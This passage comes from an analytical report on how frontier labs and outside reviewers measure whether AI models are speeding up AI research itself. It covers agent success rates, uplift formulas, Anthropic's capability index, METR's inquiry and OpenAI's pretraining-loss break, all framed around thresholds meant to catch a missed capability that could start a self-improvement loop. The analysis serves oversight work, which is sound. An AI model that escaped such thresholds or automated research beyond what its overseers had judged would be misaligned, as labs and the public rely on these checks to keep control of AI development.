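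The study also provides a rare check on line counts. For one staff member, lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in how long the work was estimated to take without AI. Line counts are therefore an imprecise measure even of the amount of work done.

### How often agents succeed

Anthropic and OpenAI also use models to judge whether agents complete what their staff ask for. At Anthropic, a session counts as a success if a Claude judge decides that the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such session, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting responsible, work that would normally have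 taken two or three days.

OpenAI sorts tasks by how long a person would need for them, and counts only those where it can establish what happened. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over the past six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction.

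These success rates reflect a model's ability more directly than agent hours or lines of code do, but they also depend on which tasks people hand over. Suppose that in January, staff give agents only the 20 easiest of 100 long tasks, and 15 succeed. By July they trust agents with 80 of the tasks, and 56 succeed. The success rate has fallen from 75% to 70%, although agents now complete nearly four times as many long tasks, so publishing only the rate would hide the improvement. Anthropic notes that changes in workload can move its rates in the short term.

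Success rates can also rise because people check less. A judge that looks for corrections will count a session as successful if the user never noticed the mistake. This is a concern because Wilmers and colleagues found that employees can't easily read all their agents' output. A company could have an expert check a sample of the sessions judged successful for errors the user missed.

If a model could automate research, people would give it long tasks and it would finish most of them without help. The intervention rate on long tasks is therefore better evidence of automation than the success rate. A model that succeeds 70% of the time with no corrections is closer to automating research than one that succeeds 90% of the time but needs three corrections per task.

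### Measures that come closer to research judgment

Most of these figures measure how much agents do. A model's ability to replace a researcher depends more on whether it can decide what is worth doing, and only a few of the published measures provide evidence about that.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list of research activities from the research group Epoch AI. The list runs from deciding what to work on, through building and running experiments, to communicating findings. Every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of runs have grown notably. High-level planning is still a very small fraction of what agents write.

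Planning's small share of tokens suggests that people still make the big decisions, as OpenAI says they do. But decisions don't take many tokens. A one-page plan may be under a thousand tokens and lead to hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. Even if agents made every plan in the company, planning would remain a small share of the total. Counting decisions and recording who made each one would be a better measure.

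Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 types. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

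The index covers whole tasks, so a thousand lines of trivial code can't inflate it as they would a line count. But some of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may come from the scale, because if many types of task sit just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a small improvement can move them all across at once. Claude also rates its own work, using records that people and agents wrote for other purposes.

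Anthropic's most direct test of judgment uses 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026. In each, a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to the detour and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

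Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement. To check that the judge didn't simply favor other Claudes, it also tested 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong. In those, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which is reassuring.

If Mythos Preview would win 64% of the time when researchers choose badly and 20% when they choose well, it would win half the time overall only if about 68% of all choices were bad (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%). Researchers at Anthropic presumably choose badly less often than that, so this rough estimate suggests the model would win less than half the time.

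This calculation assumes the judge's verdicts are correct, but hindsight distorts both sets. In the first, the judge knows that the researcher's step failed, while nobody tried the model's suggestion, and in the second, the judge knows that the researcher's step worked. The comparison between models is more reliable, since each was tested on the same 129 moments with the same kind of judge. But with so few moments, each percentage could be off by eight or nine points either way, so the gain from 51% to 64% is probably real but uncertain in size.

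Anthropic could repeat the test on each new model within days. The control set may be the more useful half, because a model that matched researchers' good choices about half the time would rival their best judgment. A rise in that match rate from 20% to 45% would be a stronger reason to reopen a threshold decision than any increase in merged code.

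## From faster coding to faster AI research

Anthropic's threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, while its best-known productivity figure is an eightfold rise in merged code. Comparing them requires estimating how much the extra code raises researchers' total output, and then how much that output speeds up the company's progress. Both estimates rest on assumptions that outsiders can't check, and different reasonable assumptions can put the same model above the threshold or well below it.

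### From code to the researcher

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most cautious conversion. When only one part of a job gets faster, the other parts limit the total gain. If coding used to take a share β of the time and AI makes it g times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

A researcher who spends half the week coding and becomes eight times as fast at it needs 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 56%, of the old time to do the same work, a speedup of about 1.8×. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2×, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

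The law fits a computer program, which has to do a fixed amount of each step, but researchers can change how much of each kind of work they do. When code is quick to write, a researcher might run five versions of an experiment instead of spending an afternoon working out which one is most promising. Code then replaces some of the thinking, and the gain can exceed 2×.

Kwa allows for this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

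research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

If AI multiplies the amount of code by M and doesn't change the other work, the researcher uplift U is M^β, where β is the share of working time spent on code. With M = 8 and β = 1/2, U = √8, or about 2.83×. Kwa chose 1/2 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable.

Cobb-Douglas assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work, and nobody knows the real one. Economists measure it with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, extra code is useless without more of everything else. Cobb-Douglas has σ = 1, and at higher values code replaces other work more easily. The general formula is

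U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1 it becomes g^β. Anthropic hasn't published g, the speedup per hour of coding. But Kwa shows that M = g^σ / U^(σ−1) if researchers divide their time to get the most research done. With M = 8, the two equations determine g and U for each value of σ.

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
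|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The uplift is a little under 3× whether code is a good or a poor replacement for other work, because the amount of code already reflects how researchers reallocated their time. If code is a poor replacement, they move hours out of coding, so an eightfold rise in code output requires AI to have made coding enormously faster. If it is a good replacement, they spend most of the week coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same rise.

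This stability is partly luck. In Kwa's approximation, σ has no effect when M is about 7.4 (e²), which is close to 8. If code output had risen only 4.4-fold, the uplift would still range only from about 2.0× to 2.2× for σ between 0.5 and 2.

The eightfold figure is also evidence against Amdahl's law as a description of research. Under Amdahl's law (σ = 0), researchers who used to code half the time could at most double the amount of code they write, because they would have no use for more. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, since Anthropic's staff surely still spend more than 17% of their time on code.

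The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at one half for simplicity while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. An eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of 2× if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding, and 4.3× if they spent 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range by finding out how its staff spent their time before 2025.

### How much of the new code counts

M^β treats every new line as worth as much as an old one, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

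AI probably speeds up low-stakes coding more than high-stakes coding. Kwa tries a version of the model in which the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers split their coding time equally between the two before AI, then AI would have to make low-stakes coding about 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast for them to produce eight times as many lines. The researcher uplift is then 2.5×. As the low-stakes share of coding time before AI rises from 30% to 90%, the uplift falls only from 2.7× to 2.3×.

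AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. There is some evidence of this from METR's 2025 trial, where Kwa could compare line counts with and without AI for ten developers. He estimates that they wrote 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), though he calls this estimate "sketchy". Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, for which the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84× to 2.08×. Under the simpler M^β, the low and high ends of the trial's interval give uplifts of 2.6× and 1.8×.

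Kwa doubts that wordy code inflates Anthropic's count by much more than a factor of two. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones. But he concedes that if coding becomes very fast, researchers may stop reading the code, which could then bloat unnoticed.

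Some AI-written code works but has little value. METR's staff have had AI diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and redo a project's whole statistical analysis for one check. Kwa considers a case where such code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code, and argues that its value has a minimum. If AI makes a job 25 times as fast, someone who spends an hour on it presumably values the result at least as much as an hour of ordinary coding by hand. Code that would have taken 25 hours by hand is then worth at least one hour, or 4% of normal. This assumes that people choose well how to spend their time. Kwa grants that they may not, since working with AI can be fun, and METR's developers in 2025 thought it was helping when it was slowing them down.

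Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, finds a twofold uplift for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one metric. Rush points out that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the eightfold rise is closer to 2.5 times as much real code, and Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6×. Rush also worries that the average depends on who contributes code. Anthropic divides by everyone who has contributed in the past twelve months, so the figure would rise if occasional contributors stopped and fall if sales staff started writing small scripts. Kwa thinks this problem is minor.

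After all these discounts, Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably over 2×, with about 2.5× as a reasonable central estimate. His model leaves out AI's help with non-coding work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the 2.83× figure would rise to 3.2×.

The same formula can be used to check the poll in which Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift from Mythos Preview at about 4×. With eight times as much code and half of time spent coding, a 4× uplift would require the rest of their work to become twice as productive. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's assessment in July that AI was mostly speeding up engineering execution, not research judgment. METR also suspected that the staff had overestimated their uplift, according to findings that Anthropic printed in the Mythos 5.1 system card, but it didn't make its own estimate.

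### From the researcher to the company

Faster researchers still have to share the same chips. Ryan Greenblatt, the author of Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, estimates the effect on algorithmic research, the search for methods that get more out of a given amount of computing power, with another Cobb-Douglas function:

research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

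The exponents add up to 1 because a company whose staff and chips both became X times as fast would do its research X times as fast. Each exponent is an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an elasticity as the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the others stay fixed. Here, 1% more output from researchers speeds up research by 0.55%.

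With the number of chips unchanged, Kwa's 2.83× uplift speeds up research by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77×. Doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5×. Kwa thinks Anthropic could reach that within a year or so, and that it would basically require AI to automate more than 90% of coding. The exponent also reduces disagreements about the first conversion. Rush's 1.6× and Kwa's 2.83× become 1.3× and 1.8×.

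Greenblatt, unlike Kwa, adjusts for the share of AI progress that comes from better algorithms, which he estimates at about two thirds. The rest comes from using more computing power to train each new model, which faster researchers don't affect. Kwa's 2.83× uplift, which speeds up algorithmic progress 1.77×, therefore speeds up overall progress by ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓, or 1.5×. Doubling the pace of overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3×. Anthropic's policy counts progress in capabilities as a whole, so 5.3× is the fairer number to compare with its threshold.

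### What a fourfold uplift implies

Anthropic made the same kind of conversion for the 4× poll result in April. It concluded that overall progress had sped up by less than 2×, and that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40×, roughly ten times as much. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, the exponent is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a 4× uplift speeds up progress by only 1.3×. With an exponent of 0.55, the same uplift would speed up progress by 2.1×, which is above the threshold.

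Greenblatt himself doesn't conclude that a 4× uplift crosses the threshold, because his allowance for training runs lowers 2.1× to about 1.75×. But he is unsure of his exponents and finds labor exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Anthropic's 0.19 applies to overall progress, and separating out the training runs as Greenblatt does raises it to about 0.25.

| Exponent on researchers' output | Research speedup from a 4× uplift | Overall research speedup from a 4× uplift | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
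|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (implied by Anthropic) | 1.4× | 1.3× | 40× |
| 0.3 (Greenblatt's low case) | 1.5× | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.55 (his best guess) | 2.1× | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 (his high case) | 2.6× | 2.1× | 3.7× |

One poll therefore gives a speedup of 1.3× or 2.1×, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. Greenblatt's low case is much closer to Anthropic's view than to his own best guess.

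Anthropic's main reason for a low exponent is that researchers have to test promising ideas at scale, which takes chips. It adds that returns to research effort diminish, so doubling progress would take far more than doubling headcount or each person's productivity. It says it used its best estimates of how progress responds to researchers' output, but it hasn't published them. In a podcast interview in February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that coding models gave a total speedup of 15% to 20%. At the time, Anthropic's staff were reporting a median uplift of 2× and a mean of 2.5× from Opus 4.6. Those figures also imply a low exponent, between about 0.15 and 0.26.

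Greenblatt is very skeptical that a 40× speedup would bring only a doubling. A researcher working 40 times as fast would have most of a working year to think about each week's experiments, and could choose and design them far more carefully. He says a doubling would take a speedup of about 8× under a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Redwood Research wants Anthropic to publish its own model, even informally, or let outsiders review it.

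The two sides may mean different things by 4×. Greenblatt takes it to mean that technical staff would have to work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, to get as much done without AI. Anthropic warned that uplift "on individual tasks" doesn't translate directly into research progress. If the staff were thinking of tasks that make up about half of their work, a task uplift of 4× is a researcher uplift of only √4, or 2×. Greenblatt's own numbers then give an overall speedup of 1.3×, the same as Anthropic's. By his numbers, doubling the overall speed takes a researcher uplift of 5.3×, which would require a task uplift of 5.3², or 28×. That is seven times what staff reported, fairly close to Anthropic's tenfold. The dispute could therefore be largely about what the employees were answering, which outsiders can't settle without the exact question.

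Part of the difference might also come from treating extra people and faster people alike. Anthropic mentions headcount and individual productivity together, but Greenblatt thinks four times as many people are much less useful than the same people working four times as fast. People working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in its model, so doubling research effort there less than doubles the rate of progress. Agents running in parallel duplicate work as extra staff do, so a lower exponent may suit them better.

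The exponent may not be constant. If chips and researchers' output are hard to substitute for each other (σ = 0.5) and the exponent starts at 0.55, an uplift of U speeds up research by a factor of 1 / (0.55/U + 0.45). An uplift of 4× then gives a 1.7× speedup, doubling research speed takes an uplift of 11×, and the speedup never exceeds about 2.2×, however large the uplift. Greenblatt's number could be right for today's uplift and Anthropic's pessimism right for larger ones. Greenblatt thinks the real relationship is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least for uplifts below about 30×.

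Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, then computing power and people can presumably substitute for each other. This approach gave a σ of 2.58. But AI models also grew, so each realistic experiment needed more chips. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the best models instead of raw computing power, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

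Under the first estimate, with an exponent that starts at 0.55, a 4× uplift speeds up research by 2.5× and overall progress by almost exactly 2×. Under the second, the same uplift has no effect unless the company can also run more large experiments. The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

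Companies could provide better evidence, without revealing much about their methods, by reporting how much of their algorithmic research spending goes to people. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a company that spends its research budget efficiently divides it in proportion to the exponents. About 55% of the money should therefore go to people if the exponent on labor is 0.55, and about a quarter if it is Anthropic's implied 0.25. Cunningham and colleagues list this division of spending among the figures that AI companies could feasibly publish, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces.

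Cunningham and colleagues also use productivity figures to ask whether AI capabilities could keep accelerating without growth in staff or chips. In their model, this happens if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. From the uplift that AI engineers report, they roughly estimate that the gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think it has been rising lately. If engineers overstate their uplift, the true figure is lower than 9%.

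If Anthropic is right that a doubling in its rate of progress takes a researcher uplift of around 40×, the doubling is a poor warning sign. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger in the early stages of a feedback loop, and its August risk report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), calls the doubling a potential early warning of far faster progress. But researchers can't become 40 times as productive while still doing a tenth of their old work by hand. By then AI would be choosing experiments and judging results as well as writing code, and Anthropic's other condition, that models could replace its researchers, would probably be close to met. A low exponent makes it less likely that a model has crossed the threshold, but it also means that a model could do most of a researcher's job before the effect was visible in the company's rate of progress.

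## Tracing faster progress back to an AI model

The search for a missed capability can also start from the other end, when a company's models begin to improve faster than before. An investigator then has to find out whether AI caused the change and, if so, which model. Four things need establishing:

1. Progress really sped up, compared with a fair baseline.
2. More chips, more staff or better human ideas don't account for the change.
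3. Researchers had a particular model early enough for it to have helped.
4. The company had judged that model to be below the threshold.

Ruling out other causes is the hardest part of tracing faster progress back to an AI model. In the example from Anthropic's policy, two normal years of progress happen in one, a gain of 81×. That gain could come from ninefold growth in computing power and a ninefold improvement in algorithms. It could also come from 27 times as much computing power and the usual threefold improvement in algorithms, in which case AI may have contributed nothing.

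### How Anthropic measures its pace

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, to check whether its models were improving faster. AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own.

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests on one scale. In its simplest form,

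expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

where a is the model's ability and d is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Since any subset of benchmarks is enough to estimate a model's ability, Anthropic can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test.

Anthropic then plots the scores against time, using only models that set a new high for the company, each at its best setting. It picks a breakpoint, fits separate straight lines to the scores before and after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. This slope ratio is 1 if progress continued at its old pace and 2 if the pace doubled.

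With Mythos Preview included, the ratio was between 1.86× and 4.3×, depending on which of three recent models Anthropic used as the breakpoint. The range is wide because so few models come after each breakpoint that one good model can look like a small or a huge acceleration. In a made-up example, an index normally gains one point a month, and a new model arrives two months after the last one and scores eight points higher. If the breakpoint is the previous model, the index has gained four points a month since then, and the ratio is 4×. If the breakpoint is ten months before the previous model, the index has gained 18 points in 12 months, and the ratio is 1.5×.

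The score for Mythos Preview was uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. Under the formula, a model three units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 95% and a model four units above it scores 98%, so their scores on an easy benchmark barely differ. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the model's score. It reran the analysis without certain groups of benchmarks and models and found the ratio fairly stable. It also recalculated the index as of each past release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out.

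Anthropic regards the index mainly as a way to rule out AI-driven acceleration, which can't have happened if progress hasn't sped up. If progress has sped up, the company still has to find the cause.

### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward and gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews, in which the people behind the advances it could identify said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admitted that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information and names METR and Epoch AI as having tested the model, but it does not say which reviewers saw the research details or what they thought of them.

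The interviews also leave out one way AI could have helped. A researcher can have an idea unaided but have it sooner because an agent coded the experiments that led to it. People who credit AI only for ideas would miss this effect. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), an Anthropic researcher later told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. The effect was probably smaller in late 2025, when the models were weaker.

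Anthropic's second reason was that the measure reflects past work. Whatever sped up the work on Mythos Preview happened before that model existed, so even if AI was responsible, it was an earlier model. This logic is sound, and anyone can check it without confidential data, but it rules out only Mythos Preview as the cause. If earlier models had caused the bend, Anthropic would have missed the capability in one of them, which it had also judged to be below the threshold.

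In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Opus 4.6, one of those earlier models, posed very little risk of automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. METR criticized the staff survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on later evidence, including its own tests.

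The third reason was that the 4× uplift staff reported would translate to less than a 2× speedup in overall progress. Outsiders could not check the staff poll or the conversion, which depends on an exponent Anthropic has not published. In July, METR urged caution about both the 4× figure and its own survey's estimate of roughly 2×.

Finally, Anthropic pointed to early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, which proved overstated when the company looked into them. It didn't identify the claims, so outsiders can't check this either. This is also weak evidence against a speedup, because AI could double the pace of research through thousands of small jobs, such as fixing code and launching experiments, without making a discovery that anyone would announce.

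The interviews were the strongest of the four reasons, and later evidence partly supports them. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn, it concluded that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in the speedup of late 2025. It thought progress was still fast a year later mostly because of AI.

### What happened after Mythos Preview

A model's effect on research appears only in the models that follow it, so the effect of Mythos Preview would be tested in the second half of 2026. In its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. METR's testing suggested that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In September, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as low for Mythos 5.1.

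Meanwhile, estimates of its pace were approaching the threshold. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic called the speedup from AI significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. There it put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the company could plausibly be above two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97×, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

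Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives two estimates from later cards.

| When | Where the estimate appears | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview card, slope ratio | 1.86× to 4.3× |
| August | Public risk report, speedup from AI | Less than 2× |
| August | METR's calculation from the private risk report | 1.97× |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5× |
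| By early November | Claude Haiku card | About 1.7× |
| November | METR's analysis of AECI, including unreleased models | 1.9× (1.5× to 2.8×) |

Some of the figures cover all progress and others only the part due to AI, but none of the later ones is close to 1×. Several are so close to 2× that the choice of method determines whether they fall above or below it.

Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told investors, in its filing to go public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its inquiry and didn't see the redacted evidence. She thinks that METR's findings, read against the policy, mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Days later, Anthropic concluded in its assessment of Mythos 5.2 that it had not crossed it.

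### What METR's inquiry could and couldn't establish

METR's inquiry at Anthropic came closest to following the four steps. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's size at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or get access to the models.

METR checked whether progress had sped up by comparing the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before it. Most of the team thought Anthropic was now improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised them. The slope ratio was 1.9×, but other reasonable assumptions, such as different distributions of task difficulty, gave ratios from 1.1× to 2.9×. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The confidence interval in the table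 is too narrow because it covers only uncertainty in the models' scores.

The baseline matters as much as the recent data, because if Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration. To guard against this, the policy requires a comparison with the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI contributed much. METR also got only 1.4× when it included models from other developers. METR's possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks than others.

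In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's public one can differ because Anthropic's probably contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of the public one at the top end. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding by agents matters more to a feedback loop. But if AI speeds up research by writing code, an index made up largely of coding tasks may also overstate how much the models have improved at everything else.

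METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the 1.9× figure is right, AI would be responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and its contribution alone would have raised progress to about 1.7× the old rate. METR called the 80% substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

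In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their uplift from the best internal model at about 12×. METR treated this as very loose evidence. With the exponent implied by Anthropic's April estimate, a 12× uplift would mean about 1.6× for overall progress, close to the 1.7× above, while Greenblatt's central figures give about 2.9×. Either the low exponent is roughly right or the staff greatly overstated their uplift.

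Faster progress may have causes other than AI doing research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that turned to METR's report in November 2026, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar break in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody attributed that break to coding agents, which were then too weak. Anthropic's rate doubled once, in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same change in training caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this argument. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

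A one-time change in training methods should raise the pace of progress and leave it there, while a feedback loop should keep raising it as each model speeds up work on the next. A year of data is too short to distinguish a steady, faster pace from a slowly accelerating one. METR saw internal figures on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that produces reasoning models, so it could examine the training-methods explanation in a way the public can't.

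Mythos may also have been a one-time jump, after which progress continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz considers this a valid reading of the public models but says that the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had a Claude model redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. That would be a lasting acceleration, but less than a doubling.

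METR's estimate is also about AI in general, while an inquiry into a missed capability needs to identify one model. The date when most staff got each model helps, because public release dates leave out models that a company keeps to itself. But Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and several unreleased models all reached staff within about eight months, and each contributed to October's progress. METR didn't single out a model either when it said the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

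### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI provided a separate kind of evidence in November 2026. Training a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen:

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This quantity is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

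Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published this figure for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because he wants developers to agree on shared safety standards that use it. The measure suits an after-the-fact inquiry because models haven't reached a ceiling on it, and it doesn't depend on scaffolds or on how people use the model.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the same unseen data from the company's own code. From 2022 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a breakpoint in February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity had been falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would predict a slowdown instead.

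The ratio is large partly because the old rate was small. According to Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), the loss changed little in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training. If the loss had fallen twice as fast before 2026, the same recent figures would give a ratio of about 3.5.

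The models got much better while the loss was flat. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Since then, the loss has broken its trend, while two broad capability indices have stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. Whatever the reason, a sevenfold change in loss does not imply a sevenfold change in the rate of progress.

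The measurement could also be wrong. OpenAI's models don't all split text into tokens in the same way, and a model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of unseen data is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham discuss how to interpret the acceleration and what further data would help. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) complains that they left out the most ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research and a stock of unused computing power almost at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Pretraining runs take perhaps three or four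 months, so there was time for one or two further steps up before GPT-6.2. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis that others have to beat.

OpenAI's usage logs support this account for the start of the acceleration. The breakpoint is February 2026, and the research behind a model released then was mostly done in 2025. The median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents was near zero as late as February and only became large over the summer. Agents could therefore hardly have caused the initial acceleration, although the median might hide the effect of a few heavy users. Agents could have contributed much more to the models that came out in the autumn. Pachocki himself expects the big effect to come later, and thinks AI could help bring about a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

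Comparing companies would help separate these explanations, because a delayed fix to OpenAI's pretraining would not show up at its competitors. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development. It leaves out reinforcement learning, so a company could stay under the limit and still improve its models with more reinforcement learning.

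### Why productivity data can stay quiet

So far the inquiry has started from acceleration that a company can see. But for several reasons, a company may see nothing unusual in its surveys or logs even when it has missed a capability in one of its models.

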